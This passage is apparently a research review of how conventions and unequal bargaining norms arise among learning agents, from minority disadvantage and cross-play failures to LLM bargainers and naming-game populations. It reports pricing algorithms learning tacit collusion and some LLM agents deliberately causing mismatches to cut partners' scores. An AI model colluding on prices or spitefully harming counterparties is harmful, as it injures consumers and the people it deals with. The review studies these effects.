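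- With tags, one group can end up always asking for 70 and the other always asking for 30, but only if the starting preferences already lean that way.

The last result matters most for explaining how inequality begins. Weisbuch gave one group roughly neutral starting preferences and varied those of the other. The unequal norm appeared when the second group started with a strong enough preference for 70, but never when starting preferences were random and unbiased. He concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination but doesn't create it, and suggests that the original bias might come from wars and invasions.

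That conclusion doesn't hold for every learning rule. *The cultural Red King effect* (O’Connor, 2017) used agents much like the original ones, except that they began with no memories and chose their first demands at random. In one set of runs, agents in two groups of ten could demand 45, 50 or 55 per cent of the total, and they were risk-averse, meaning that each extra unit was worth less to them than the last. Only about a third of the runs ended with equal splits between the groups. In the rest, one group got more, although neither had started with an advantage.

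The two studies differ in more than the learning rule. O'Connor's groups were small, so chance could easily make one of them more aggressive in the first few rounds. A 45/55 split is also much closer to equality than 30/70. Unequal norms can therefore emerge without an initial bias, at least in small populations, but nobody has shown that they emerge under most plausible learning rules.

A convention from elsewhere could also provide the bias. O’Connor simulated groups whose members brought existing norms with them, as people do when they enter a new workplace. When the groups first met, there was some probability that majority members would ask for the high share and minority members for the low one. Otherwise, both chose at random. After that, they relied on their own experience. The more often agents started from the old norm, the more likely the majority was to end up with the larger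 share in the new setting.

### Why a small group can end up with less

Group size can also affect the outcome, because members of a small group meet members of a large group more often than the reverse, and so learn about them faster. If pairing is random and 10 agents in a population of 100 form a minority, a minority agent needs about 11 deals to see ten demands from the majority, while a majority agent needs about 99 to see ten from the minority. The minority therefore adapts to the majority's early behaviour before the majority has learned much about the minority. If those early demands are varied, the safest reply is often a low demand. Once the minority has settled on low demands, the majority gradually learns to ask for more. Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect, after cases in biology in which the slower-evolving of two species gains the advantage.

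Bruner simulated bargaining between two groups whose members adopted strategies that did well in their own group, and who could demand 4, 5 or 6 units out of 10. When the groups were equal in size, nearly 60 per cent of runs ended in equal splits and each group came out ahead in about 20 per cent. When the minority was 1 per cent of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62 per cent of runs and the larger share in fewer than 7 per cent. The simulation shows that a minority can end up disadvantaged without prejudice or a difference in ability, though Bruner doesn't claim that this explains most real disadvantage.

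O'Connor found that learning faster becomes an advantage instead of a handicap when the low demand is only 10 or 20 per cent of the total. If an opponent is equally likely to make any of the three demands, asking for 30 in the 30/50/70 game earns 30, and asking for 70 earns about 23 on average. In a 20/50/80 game, asking for 20 earns 20 and asking for 80 earns about 27, so fast learners tend to move toward the high demand before the other group does. This advantage is weaker than the handicap because these games usually end in equal splits. When agents were made risk-averse, the minority was again at a disadvantage.

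Mutual suspicion also hurts the minority. O'Connor ran the 30/50/70 game with 18 majority agents and 2 minority agents, and varied the chance that an agent would ask for 70 the first time it met someone from the other group. As that chance increased, the share of runs in which the majority ended up with 70 rose from 20 to about 85 per cent. Both groups were equally suspicious, but the minority met the other group's high demands more often and learned to give in.

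Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the prediction with 112 people in 14 sessions, who bargained repeatedly for real money in two groups that differed only in size. Members of the smaller groups earned less on average, and the gap developed as people learned to bargain. Mohseni and colleagues call the results statistically significant and suggestive, and say further studies are needed to establish how much the effect matters outside the laboratory.

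## Do conventions learned by reinforcement survive a change of partner?

Agents that learn by reinforcement usually bring to a new partner the behavior they learned with the old one. If the new partner learned a different convention, both can lose most of what they used to earn. Self-play hides this problem because agents that train together adjust to each other until their demands are compatible.

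Conventions learned in training can fail in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs are paired. Suppose separate runs in the 30/50/70 game are equally likely to end at each of the three splits. A buyer from one run and a seller from another are then equally likely to land in any of the nine cells of the payoff table, and on average they share about 58 units instead of 100. They may repair a mismatch if they keep learning, but if their developers have stopped the learning, it can last as long as they deal with each other.

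### Conventions from habit

Early work asked whether simple learners could form conventions at all. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) had 24 agents gather berries of five colours on a grid. Each agent usually earned 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster when more of the field was the same colour, so all the agents would gain from a field of one colour, but they preferred different colours. Agents could replant unripe berries in a different colour, though this took time they could have spent eating. With two groups and two colours, the game has the same strategic structure as the battle of the sexes.

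Each agent had its own neural network and started without knowing the rules. It did no planning and learned only from its own rewards, much as people acquire habits.

In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups with other favourites. At first each group planted its own colour. Then the blue group, and later the yellow group, learned to plant red. In another test, the field started entirely yellow, and the agents made little effort to change it even when all 24 preferred red. Habit can therefore establish a convention that some agents dislike and preserve one that none of them prefer.

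All 24 agents learned together and played in every episode, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with unfamiliar agents. But habit learners find change particularly hard, because they can't infer from new circumstances that they should act differently. Köster and colleagues compare them to two people rowing a boat who have to find a new rhythm by trial and error when the wind changes.

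### Partners with different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested agents with partners from other training runs. They used two games that each have one obvious form of cooperation: the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, where cooperating means leaving each other's coins alone. They also used two bargaining games, one of which was the repeated meeting game described earlier, with payoffs of (4, 1) at one place and (2, 2) at the other.

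The other was a modified Coin Game. Two coins appear on a grid at the same time: a shared coin, which the players can collect only by stepping onto it together, and a private coin, which only the player of the matching colour can collect. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total reward, but one player benefits more from it. A fairer arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a private coin as compensation.

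One learning method trained agents to maximise a chosen welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the pair as a whole. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two players' values, the utilitarian function is $V_1+V_2$. The inequity-averse function subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards:

$$V_1+V_2-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,|e_1-e_2|\,\right],$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are running totals that give recent rewards more weight, and β sets the size of the penalty. Each agent also learned a way to punish a partner that stopped cooperating.

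In the two games with one obvious form of cooperation, agents typically cooperated with partners from other runs. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with such partners when both agents had the same welfare function, and much worse when their functions differed. The table gives scores for the modified Coin Game, where 0 means the agents failed to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions.

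| | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| **First player utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| **First player inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 |

One mismatch is disastrous and the other almost harmless, probably because the game favours one player. If the disadvantaged player takes private coins as compensation, a utilitarian partner may treat this as cheating. Stastny and colleagues confirm that agents sometimes punished partners for acting on a different idea of fairness. With the functions reversed, the favoured player would allow compensation that the other never takes. The 30/50/70 game has a similar asymmetry, since two players who ask for too much get nothing, but if they ask for too little they only leave some units unclaimed.

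Agents can also fail to coordinate even when nobody has given them different ideas of fairness. Stastny and colleagues tried a second method, LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect the other's learning. In the meeting game, LOLA agents settled on different meeting places in different runs, and agents from different runs then did badly when paired. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents from all runs cooperated with each other.

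The loss between agents with the same welfare function may be larger in practice than in these tests, because Stastny and colleagues discarded the utilitarian runs of the meeting game that ended at the more equal outcome. A company that trains only one agent might not notice that its run had reached an unusual outcome.

In any mismatched pair, each agent would do at least as well by switching to its partner's convention, because that convention is an equilibrium. But if both switch, they are mismatched again. Punishment can make things worse. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in some repeated games, two agents with reasonable but different norms can end up punishing each other forever. In the 30/50/70 game, two such agents would each ask for 70 in every round and get nothing.

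### A Diplomacy agent among strangers

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and submit their orders simultaneously. A player can support another's attack, but only if the supporting order matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so allies need some shared understanding of who will attack and who will support.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 87 per cent against top human players over 26 games, or 78 per cent after an adjustment to reduce the effect of chance. Conventions matter little in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an equilibrium strategy protects a player whichever equilibrium the opponent has learned.

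Bakhtin and colleagues had one agent play the seven-player game with six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would score about 14.3 per cent. SearchBot, an earlier agent, had learned from human games. The "human-based agent" in the table started from human games and then improved by reinforcement learning.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
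| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| human-based agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| human-based agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | human-based agent | 2.2% |

The comparison between the two DORA runs is the most informative because they differed only in their random seed. If one had simply been stronger, it should have scored above 14.3 per cent as the single agent, but both scored well below that. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs had reached different equilibria. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, and a Diplomacy score doesn't distinguish disputes over how to divide gains from failures to coordinate.

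### Pricing algorithms that stop colluding

When agents have little to dispute, self-play can also exaggerate how well they will cooperate. Earlier simulations had shown that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the firms. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested whether such algorithms would still keep prices high with unfamiliar rivals.

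They trained pairs of Q-learners that set prices for two competing products and could see both prices from the previous period. Training usually stopped once neither algorithm's preferred price had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured collusion with the index

$$M=\frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^C-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average total profit, $\pi^N$ is the profit in the one-round equilibrium, and $\pi^C$ is the highest profit the firms could make together. The index is therefore 0 when the firms compete as they would in a single round, and 1 when they collude perfectly.

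When Eschenbaum and colleagues matched the algorithms with rivals from other runs, collusion disappeared, and further play alone didn't restore it. The algorithms had learned to respond to how a particular rival played, and the new rivals played differently. If the algorithms kept learning, they could collude again, but this took so many periods that it would probably be impractical in a real market.

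Hiding the rival's price made collusion more durable. An algorithm that saw only its own last price had to learn a simpler pattern, which in some market conditions also worked with new rivals. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore advise regulators to watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) qualifies this result by treating each firm's choice of pretrained strategy as a game. When firms had equal costs, every type of algorithm tested, including Q-learners and language models, had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices, but collusion was much weaker when costs differed. Collusion can therefore survive separate training if firms choose their strategies with their rivals' likely choices in mind.

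### Language models trained to bargain

Two 2026 studies used reinforcement learning to train language models to bargain. Both tested the models with partners they had not trained with, but neither paired models trained in separate runs with each other.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to haggle over everyday goods. Each side had a reservation price, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's reservation price was always higher than the seller's, so every failure to agree wasted a possible gain.

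In joint training, one model played both roles and earned a reward equal to its share of that gain, so one might expect it to learn an even split. The table shows the change in the average agreed price from the untrained model, as a percentage of the available gain. Positive numbers are changes in the seller's favour. GRPO and CISPO are two training algorithms.

| Who knows both reservation prices | GRPO | CISPO |
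|---|---|---|
| both sides | +7.4 | +5.6 |
| only the seller | +1.2 | −4.0 |
| only the buyer | +18.8 | +21.5 |
| neither side | +15.3 | +22.5 |

Prices usually moved toward the seller, although the change of 1.2 was not statistically significant. With CISPO, the price moved slightly toward the buyer when only the seller was fully informed. These are changes from the untrained model's prices, so they don't show how far the final prices were from an even split.

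The jointly trained model also made fewer deals when one or both sides lacked information. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both reservation prices, the seller's average share of the possible gain rose by 15 percentage points and the buyer's fell by 22, so their combined share fell from 90 per cent before training to 83 per cent. The study's main text reports that joint self-play reduced the total by up to 14 percentage points, but its appendix lists that figure for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer and gives 8 points for self-play.

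In one example, the buyer would pay up to $6.17 for a bag of salt and the seller would accept as little as $4.52. Two untrained models agreed on $5.84. After joint training with CISPO, the seller opened at $7.00 and the buyer eventually agreed to $6.50, more than the salt was worth to it. The price offers became more aggressive, while the wording of the messages stayed bland and friendly.

Both training algorithms favoured the seller overall, which suggests that the advantage wasn't just an accident of one run. But both started from the same model, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't establish why sellers gained, so a different model might favour buyers.

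The jointly trained model kept its habits when paired with the untrained model. It raised the agreed price by 9 to 27 per cent of the available gain as a seller, and lowered it by at most 12 per cent as a buyer. The untrained model had not learned a rival convention, however, so this test shows how well the trained model did against a weaker bargainer, not whether two trained agents would reach a deal.

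Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained buyers and sellers separately, each against an untrained partner, and both learned to get much better prices. When only the seller knew both reservation prices, the CISPO-trained seller got an average price slightly above the most that buyers should have paid, but its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points. Pairing such a seller with a similarly trained buyer would directly test cross-play. Both might hold out for prices the other would refuse, like two players who each ask for 70.

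#### An unfamiliar but fixed opponent

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) tested their models against an opponent that was not part of the training. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Finally, they bargained with GPT-4.1 and with the new opponent, o3-mini. The table shows how much of the available gain the smaller model won as a buyer when it made a deal.

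| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| after imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| after reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% |

Most of the model's improvement from imitation carried over to o3-mini, but reinforcement learning removed it against both opponents. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Part of the reward depended on the model's share of the gain, and that part was zero both when the model sensibly walked away and when it accepted a loss. Training therefore rewarded closing deals more than refusing bad ones.

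This eagerness carried over too. In some negotiations no price could benefit both sides. The smaller model accepted a loss as a seller in 4 per cent of these negotiations with o3-mini before any training, 0.25 per cent after imitation, and 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning.

General habits such as holding out or closing quickly can therefore survive a change of partner. The study doesn't show whether a convention can survive one, because GPT-4.1 was fixed during training and couldn't develop a convention jointly with the Qwen models. Bergemann and colleagues chose a fixed opponent partly to prevent the two sides from adapting to each other in unhelpful ways.

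### Training with varied partners

An agent that has met many kinds of partner has less reason to rely on one partner's habits. Bergemann and colleagues suggest training against several models, or against earlier versions of the model being trained, but they haven't tested either idea.

Suppose a buyer trains with many sellers, of whom 60 per cent always ask for 70 and the rest always ask for 50. If it deals with each seller only once, it does best to ask for 30. If it deals with each seller for ten rounds and remembers earlier rounds, it can ask for 50 first and drop to 30 if that fails. This earns an average of 362 units per seller, compared with 300 for always asking for 30. The buyer has learned something like partial pooling, which it can keep using after training stops.

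But sellers can exploit this buyer, like any buyer that adapts to each seller, by holding out for 70 even if they would have accepted 50. If every seller does this, the buyer earns 270 from each, less than if it had always asked for 30.

The choice of training partners also matters. Learning from human games helped the Diplomacy agent play with SearchBot, which had also learned from humans, but did not help it play with DORA. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that penalises an agent for straying too far from a model of human play. The method predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and produced much stronger play. It needs good data on how future partners behave, and in bargaining it could teach an agent to accept an unfair custom.

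### Accepting more than one idea of fairness

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. In their version, each agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner appears to follow a different function, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as cheating.

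In the modified Coin Game, the worst mismatch had scored 0.12. The score rose to 0.91 when the utilitarian player became willing to accept either function, and to 0.69 when the inequity-averse player did so instead. In the meeting game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

This agreement puts the flexible agent at a disadvantage, because an agent that accepts either function ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. The table shows the resulting incentives in the meeting game, where the first player prefers the place with payoffs of (4, 1) and the second prefers the one with payoffs of (2, 2). It leaves out any rounds lost before they agree and assumes that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either place.

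| | Second player flexible | Second player inflexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First player flexible** | 3, 1.5 | **2, 2** |
| **First player inflexible** | **4, 1** | 0, 0 |

Each player does best by being inflexible if the other is flexible, and flexible if the other is not. The two equilibria are in bold, and the players rank them differently. A company choosing how flexible to make its agent therefore faces another bargaining problem.

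The method is also limited in practice because Stastny and colleagues write the list of welfare functions by hand and their agents know each other's rewards. Real bargainers often have good reason to hide what a deal is worth to them.

### Making a clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer take a different approach, which they call a safe Pareto improvement. The people or companies the agents represent agree in advance to change their agents' instructions. The change must leave none of them worse off than under the original instructions, however the agents would have bargained, and it must sometimes leave them better off.

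In the 30/50/70 game, a buyer and a seller might agree that if their agents' demands clash, they will trade a smaller amount and take 20 units each instead of nothing. Compatible demands have the same result as before. The buyer and seller don't have to agree on what counts as a fair split of the full 100 units.

The guarantee holds only if the agents choose their demands as though a clash still paid nothing. Suppose the buyer's agent thinks the seller's is equally likely to ask for 50 or 70. If a clash pays nothing, asking for 50 earns 25 on average, so the agent asks for 30, which it expects to get either way. If a clash pays 20, asking for 50 earns 35 on average, so it asks for 50. If the seller's agent then asks for 70, the fallback leaves both sides worse off, with 20 each instead of the 30 and 70 they would have agreed on without it.

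Each side must therefore be able to trust that the other hasn't made its agent more demanding because of the fallback. The sides must also agree on the fallback, and one may want 25/15 instead of 20/20. Even when everything works, a clash wastes 60 of the 100 units. A more generous fallback would waste less, but if it gave an agent more than 30, that agent would do better to clash with a demand for 70 than to accept the remaining 30.

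## Do populations of language-model agents form conventions?

The language models in the last section learned to bargain through training. A model can also learn from a record of past meetings in its prompt, and a group of such agents can develop a convention as they meet one another. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the naming game, in which paired agents try to choose the same arbitrary label and have no conflict over which one to choose.

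### The naming game in a prompt

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, designed the experiment that most later studies follow. The program repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24, all running on the same model. Each agent chooses one of ten letters as a name. If they choose the same letter, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50.

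Before each choice, the agent receives a prompt with these parts:

1. the rules, the payoffs and the goal of earning as many points as possible;
2. the names that it and its partners chose in its last five meetings, with the points it earned;
3. its total score over those meetings;
4. the list of names, in a new random order each time.

The prompt misleadingly describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2, so five meetings with five different agents look like five rounds against one opponent. The agents therefore pool all their counterparties in one record, whether or not the model would have done so without this description. They also cannot know that a population exists, and they earn nothing extra if everyone agrees.

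Populations of agents running on each of the four models tested still settled on a single name. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 rounds of play across the population, and the older Llama 2 took longer. In tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents reached agreement, and so did populations choosing from all 26 letters. But when the letter A was available, individual agents already preferred it overwhelmingly, so they had little to negotiate.

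### A preference that single agents don't have

A simpler version with two names, Q and M, shows how agreement develops. Llama 3.1 repeated its choice 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. With only two names, both habits mean choosing the name the last partner chose.

If agents always copied their last partner after a mismatch, no convention would form. When an agent about to say Q met one about to say M, they would swap names, and the number of agents using each name would stay the same. Agreement must therefore come from the cases where agents don't copy, which become more common once agents have two meetings to consider. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 copied its last partner after a mismatch.

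| Meeting before the mismatch | Partner had just said Q | Partner had just said M |
|---|---|---|
| a match | 84% | 94% |
| another mismatch | 45% | 85% |

Agents adopt M more readily than they abandon it, so M becomes more common with each exchange. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears only when agents interact. Agents with no history chose the two names about equally often, but populations favored M.

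| Model | First choices that were M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 |

The Claude result is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The choice of names matters too. Llama 3 populations always preferred X to Y and Alice to Bob, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

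### How many committed agents does it take?

Committed agents always use the same name, whatever others do. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how many it takes to overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful meetings that used one name, then made some of the agents say the other name every time.

| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
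| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q with no committed agents. The Llama 3 figures are the least certain, because they come from three runs instead of ten, and those agents remembered only three meetings. In a comparable experiment with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

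A minority can win because the agents it converts go on to convert others. Suppose ordinary agents say whichever name they heard from most of their last five partners. If 25 per cent of a large population is committed to a new name, about 10 per cent of ordinary agents will have heard it from at least three of their last five partners. Those agents switch, which raises the share using the new name to 33 per cent. At that share, about 20 per cent of ordinary agents will hear the new name from most of their partners, so the share rises again and keeps rising until everyone has switched. If only 10 per cent are committed, fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary agents switch at first, and the new name never spreads beyond about 11 per cent of the population. The tipping point for this rule is about 17 per cent. Real models have tipping points far above or below that because they treat the two names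 differently and give different weight to old successes.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* ran a similar test on small open-weight models and compared the results with human data. Human groups in the naming game always form a convention, and ten of the twelve models did so in at least 90 per cent of runs. Of the nine that went on to the committed-minority test, two changed convention when 20 per cent of agents were committed, and five needed 30 or 40 per cent. The other two did not change at 40 per cent, the largest share tested. None of the models had a threshold in the human range, which is 21 to 25 per cent according to the study.

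### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Researchers have written about coordination games for decades, and language models were probably trained on much of that work. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that populations of language-model agents may only be reproducing published results. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge on one option.

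Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the names would not help, because the models could still recognize the kind of game from its payoffs. A convincing test would need a game the models had never seen. They add that people have the same problem to some extent, since economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do.

They also object that the program makes agents that have just matched keep only the matching name. This rule makes further matches more likely by construction, so they consider it trivial that agents repeat the name.

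Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that agreement between pairs can hinder agreement across a population. Suppose agents A and B have matched on Q, and C and D have matched on M. If each follows the models' recommendation and keeps using its successful name, A and C will mismatch every time they meet. The population reaches a single name only because agents sometimes give up a name that has worked.

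They also asked each model five times whether it was playing one opponent or a whole population, and every model answered "one opponent" every time. A model that followed what it had read would therefore be following advice for two players, and following that advice strictly would leave the population divided.

The objection to the matching rule does not matter much. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports later simulations in which agents forget the oldest of their five meetings, and nearly all populations still converge.

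The argument about prior exposure to coordination games is harder to settle. Barrie and Törnberg show that models can answer direct questions about these games, but not that models use this information when they play. In the benchmark of twelve small models, a model's ability to name an experiment didn't predict its behaviour in it. The literature on coordination games also gives no reason for Llama 3.1 to favour M over Q, so exposure to that literature alone can't explain the collective bias.

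One argument in the reply by Flint Ashery and colleagues is less persuasive. They say that committed minorities should fail if agents are following a memorised strategy, because those agents would keep to an established convention. But a model that has learned how coordination games work would also drop a name that keeps failing.

The language models may well have learned from their training data how to behave in a single meeting. The convention would still arise from the meetings, as it does in Young's model, where the programmer supplies the rule each agent follows. The experiments can't show whether language models would find a workable rule in an unfamiliar game.

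#### When there is nothing to negotiate

Sometimes agents agree because they started with the same preference. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. The program had given every agent the same list of names in the same order. In the five models for which detailed records survive, the agents matched in all of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list.

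When each agent received its own shuffled list, these five models needed 75 to 129 meetings and still settled on the same name as before. They evidently shared a preference for that letter as well as for the top of the list. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, took at least 14 times as long as before and reached agreement in only two out of three runs. For comparison, simple simulated agents with no preferences need about 2,000 meetings.

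Small changes to the prompt also affected whether conventions formed. Phi-3 agents formed one in 90 per cent of runs when the prompt described their character in a sentence, but in none when it gave the same description in a table. Agents using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 always formed a convention when the prompt described them as self-interested, and never did otherwise. A result from one model and one prompt is therefore a poor guide to language models in general.

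### Larger populations are more predictable

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for very large populations. Flint and colleagues avoided this by recording how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history. An agent that remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 histories, so a program can look up the probabilities instead of running the model again. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a model in the Qwen family, using eleven pairs of words that often reveal social bias.

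In some cases interaction strengthened a preference that single agents already had, and in others it created a preference or reversed one. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of different models started from nearly the same point, but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations settled on "his".

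Chance had less effect on the outcome in larger populations. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72, 98 and 100 per cent as the population grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

An equation for very large populations explains why. Let $s_h$ be the share of agents whose memory contains history $h$, and let $T(a,b,h)$ be the probability that an agent with history $a$ has history $h$ after meeting an agent with history $b$. Then $s_h$ changes over time at the rate

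$$\sum_{a,b} T(a,b,h)\,s_a\,s_b\;-\;s_h.$$

The sum counts agents whose history becomes $h$ through any kind of meeting, and the last term counts agents whose history changes from $h$ to something else. Because the equation has no randomness and every agent starts with an empty memory, a large enough population always follows the same path to the same word. Both words may be stable once everyone uses them, but the population can reach only one from empty memories.

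In Young's model, early accidents can determine which convention a population adopts. Accidents also matter in small populations of language models, but in large ones they average out and the model's own tendencies determine the convention. A company that deploys thousands of copies of one model might therefore get the same convention every time, but it couldn't reliably predict which one by testing a single copy. Large Llama 3.1 populations were an exception on two of the eleven pairs, where they failed to agree at all.

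### Networks and memory

In most of these experiments, any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the same stored probabilities to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents that can meet only their neighbours in a network.

Sparse networks usually slowed agreement. When each agent had four neighbours, QwQ-32B populations took up to 12 times as long to agree as when any two agents could meet, but with 16 neighbours they took less than twice as long. Llama 3.1 didn't follow this pattern, and for some pairs of words a sparse network was faster.

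The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions were GPT-4o populations. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, and "he" won every run when each agent had four neighbours.

Committed agents had a much larger effect when they were well connected. Passaro and colleagues tested populations of 10,000 in which some agents, called hubs, had far more neighbours than others. To overturn a convention, committed agents typically had to make up 3 per cent of the population if they were the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest neighbours. For most of the models, conventions were easier to overturn in populations on networks than in populations where any two agents could meet.

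The length of agents' memories also affects how fast a group settles on a name, and the direction of the effect depends on the network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times with groups of 16 agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent had three neighbours and remembered its last two, five or ten meetings. In decentralised networks, where short chains of neighbours connect everyone, longer memories made groups settle more slowly. In centralised networks, which contain tighter clusters, longer memories made groups settle faster, but often with several names still in use. Each cluster had reached its own convention, and its members had little reason to abandon a name that worked with most of their neighbours.

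### In bargaining, conceding has a price

These studies don't directly test whether language models form bargaining conventions. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have had a population of language models repeatedly play a demand or ultimatum game with changing partners and remember the results. Flint Ashery and colleagues leave unequal payoffs to future work. The benchmark with twelve small models includes ultimatum games, but each is played only once, so no convention could develop. The naming-game populations each consisted of copies of one model, so they don't show what happens when strong and weak models mix, and none used a leading model from 2026.

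A match on M earns the same 100 points as a match on Q, so neither agent loses by conceding, just as people lose nothing by accepting a partner's name for an abstract figure. Unlike bargainers, these agents therefore never have a reason to hold out for better terms.

In the naming game, copying a partner also looks the same as making the best reply to one, because both mean saying the same name. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that fictitious play described their agents well. An agent following this rule predicts its partner's next choice from recent meetings and makes the best reply, much like the first kind of learner described earlier, for which the theory of bargaining conventions is most developed. But an agent that copied the most common recent name would behave identically in this game.

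In bargaining, copying and best-replying would lead to very different results. Suppose buyers and sellers are dividing 100 units, with buyers asking for 70 and sellers for 30, and everyone starts to copy the last demand they heard, so that the buyer and seller swap demands after each deal. Eventually about half of each side asks for 70 and half asks for 30. A quarter of meetings then fail, another quarter leave 40 units unclaimed, and the average pair shares 65 units instead of 100. Agents that made best replies would keep the 70/30 split indefinitely. The naming game does not show which would happen.

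For the same reason, the thresholds for committed agents don't carry over to bargaining. An agent that gives in to a committed speaker of M then says M to other agents. A buyer who gives in to a seller committed to 70 asks for 30, which affects other sellers only if they notice that buyers are asking for less.

Competitive behaviour could also matter more. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that their agents sometimes treated the partner as an opponent and deliberately chose a mismatch, losing points themselves to reduce the partner's score, even though the game gave them no reason to compete.

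Prior reading is also a more serious problem for bargaining experiments. The literature gives no reason to prefer one letter to another, but it contains a great deal about what people offer and refuse in the ultimatum game. The reply by Flint Ashery and colleagues mentions informal trials in early 2024 in which most models, when asked, answered that they had based their ultimatum-game choices on published research. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model chose, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* tested behaviour directly. Responders received offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100, in a version of the game where refusing earned them 40 points, so they should have refused every offer below 40.

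Only one of the twelve models did so consistently, and it was the only one trained specifically to reason. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have earned it more. Its cut-off was close to the one researchers usually report for people. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10. If a population of models like Qwen3-32B settled on familiar terms, it would be hard to tell whether the agents had developed a convention or had started with one.

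## Do language-model negotiators adapt to each counterparty or treat all alike?

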